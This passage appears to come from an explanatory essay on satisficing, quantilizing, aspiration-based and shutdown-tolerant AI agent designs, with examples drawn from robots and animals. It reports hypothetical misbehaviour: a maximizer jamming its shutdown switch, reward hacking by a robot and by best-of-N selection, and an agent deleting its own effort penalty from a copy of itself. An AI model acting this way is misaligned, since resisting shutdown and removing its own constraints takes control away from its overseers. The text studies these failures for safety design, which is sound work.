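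Satisficing does not change this proportion. If an agent picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5, it always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0 and survives half the time in the other four, so its average chance of survival is again 2/3. Any rule based only on the utilities gives the same average, because it selects each outcome equally often over the six orders. In the real world, an agent that stays active and holds resources can reach many more outcomes, so the proportion in which it survives could be much higher.

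The theorem is about most ways of reassigning utilities among outcomes, but designers don't choose goals that way. Turner and Tadepalli say their results do not prove that people will build power-seeking AI. The results are not a concern if the agent's goals match human interests, and they don't apply if its decisions aren't retargetable. They also seem less worrying if changing the goal redirects only the agent's immediate actions, not the final outcomes.

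Thorstad challenges the counting in an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, which treats shutdown as one outcome among many. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most goals now favor entering Dreamland. Anyone who objects that a sensible agent would see all these states as roughly equivalent has to give up the assumption that every state counts separately.

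This criticism weakens the theorem as a forecast. Designers of homeostatic agents also tend to choose targets close to present conditions, such as 50 full tanks and a flowing river. These targets are far from a random sample of all goals. The theorem is still a good reason not to assume that an agent is safe merely because it accepts a "good enough" result.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that restricts which good-enough option the agent may take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an agent that starts from a base distribution of actions, for instance one weighted by how likely a person is to take each action. A $q$-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. At $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a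 maximizer restricted to actions in that distribution.

The guarantee follows from a simple limit on probabilities. If $D(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans a human operator might choose would ruin the river despite scoring very well on stored water. A maximizer might choose such a plan every time, but a 0.1-quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring 10% of the operator's plans, would choose one at most once in 1,000 decisions on average. For any harm the designers forgot to measure, the expected amount is at most 10 times what it would be if the operator chose the plans.

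The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many decisions. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the chance of ruining the river at least once is about 10% under the base distribution but can reach 63% with the 0.1-quantilizer. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and that the method depends crucially on a good base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that lowering $q$ seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers, but MIRI points out that building a maximizer may be so rare in the base distribution that a quantilizer would seldom do it.

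Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also needs a limit on hidden benefits. Suppose half the actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and half a hidden cost of 10. The base distribution looks harmless because these effects average zero, but the top-ranked actions might all come from the costly half. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes this as the realistic case for a fully general, autonomous task, since even an ordinary action can have very large effects later. Quantilizers may still suit narrower tasks in which doing slightly better than a person is enough.

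Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, the agent had to make a one-legged robot hop but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory provided a guarantee.

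*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a related idea on robots. A robot-control model proposed 75 candidate actions, and a second model scored them. Always taking the top score favors actions that the scorer has overrated. Choosing at random with a preference for high scores raised the rate of safe task completion about 8 to 9 percentage points above the 43.8% achieved without selection. Too much randomness lost most of this gain, and no single setting was best in every test. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect such limits: weaker optimization does not repair an unreliable reward signal.

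### Aiming for an average

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have designed agents that aim for a particular expected total, called an aspiration, instead of the highest one. Before it starts, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. Any aspiration $E$ between them is feasible. At each step, the agent picks one action with an expected result $a^-$ at or below $E$ and another with a result $a^+$ at or above it. It then takes the second action with probability

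$$p = \frac{E - a^-}{a^+ - a^-}$$

If the water-storing agent wants an average of 50 tanks and its two candidate plans average 45 and 60, it chooses the 60-tank plan a third of the time. After each step it adjusts the aspiration to the new situation and repeats the process. Heitzig and colleagues proved that the expected total equals the original aspiration exactly if the agent's model of the world is correct.

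Giving an agent a target to meet on average removes the incentive to do better than the target, and usually leaves many ways to hit it. But meeting a target on average doesn't rule out extreme outcomes. Heitzig and colleagues describe an agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its preindustrial level. It could meet this target by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

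The developers want to use the agent's freedom of choice to avoid such plans, by adding safety criteria and some randomness. Simple criteria did not work well. In one example, an agent had a week to collect 14 apples and could harvest at most six a day. A criterion meant to keep its aspirations moderate made it harvest six apples on each of the first two days. A similar criterion made it harvest none for four days and then rush at the end. The developers are exploring criteria that account for what happens further ahead, and they have set aside the problem of an agent that gets *other* agents to maximize.

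### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an agent design that specifically addresses shutdown. The agent prefers some outcomes to others when it runs for the same length of time in both, but has no preference between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. It rejects a plan if some alternative does at least as well for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one.

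Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operators will shut the agent down early. If the agent leaves the switch alone, it scores 10 with an early shutdown and 50 with a late one, for an average of 30. Jamming the switch lowers the score by 1 point and reduces the chance of an early shutdown to 10%. The average becomes $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 49 = 45$, so a maximizer jams it. Thornley's agent compares the scores for each shutdown time, 9 with 10 and 49 with 50, and leaves the switch alone.

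Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between early and late shutdown would choose the late one if someone added the smallest bonus to it, whereas an agent that lacks a preference between them would still lack one after the bonus. An agent that follows the rule perfectly will never give up anything to change when it shuts down.

This guarantee is narrow because the rule would not forbid jamming the switch if the agent gave up nothing to do it, or if the jamming were a side effect of useful work. The rule also doesn't limit what the agent does while it is running, and the agent may still maximize among outcomes of equal length. A capable agent also might not keep these incomplete preferences, since they could lead it to trade one option for a second it can't rank against the first, then trade the second for a slightly worse version of the first.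 It can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up, but in some situations that makes it act as if its preferences were complete.

### Effort, fatigue and competing needs

Animals with bounded needs also make their future more certain. Squirrels bury nuts for the winter, and beavers build dams that keep the entrances to their lodges underwater. Honeybees keep storing honey as long as they have flowers and empty comb, so beekeepers can take the surplus. The need to keep energy and temperature at fixed levels can therefore still drive an animal to reshape its surroundings.

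A squirrel stops burying nuts mostly because digging uses energy, tires its muscles, and takes time it could spend eating or watching for hawks. It also has to meet all its needs with one body. The rats that ran into the cold for food had to give up some warmth because each rat had to fetch the food itself.

Humans show what can happen when these limits loosen. People need to keep their core temperature near 37°C, just as their ancestors did, but they now do so with power stations, gas pipelines and cities full of heated buildings. Some human ambitions are unbounded, so this doesn't prove that bounded needs alone would lead so far. But it does show that agents with bodily set points can have a very long reach once tools reduce the effort required.

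An artificial agent may at first have few of an animal's limits. Software does not tire while it has power, and an agent that can copy itself can attend to all its needs at once. Designers who want an animal's restraint would therefore have to add its limits as well as its set points. They could give the agent a fixed budget of energy, money and computing time, count whatever its helpers use against that budget, and make it choose between its objectives. The agent must not be able to change the budget. Byrnes's lazy agent also had a penalty for effort, but the penalty was a few lines of code that the agent could delete from a copy of itself.
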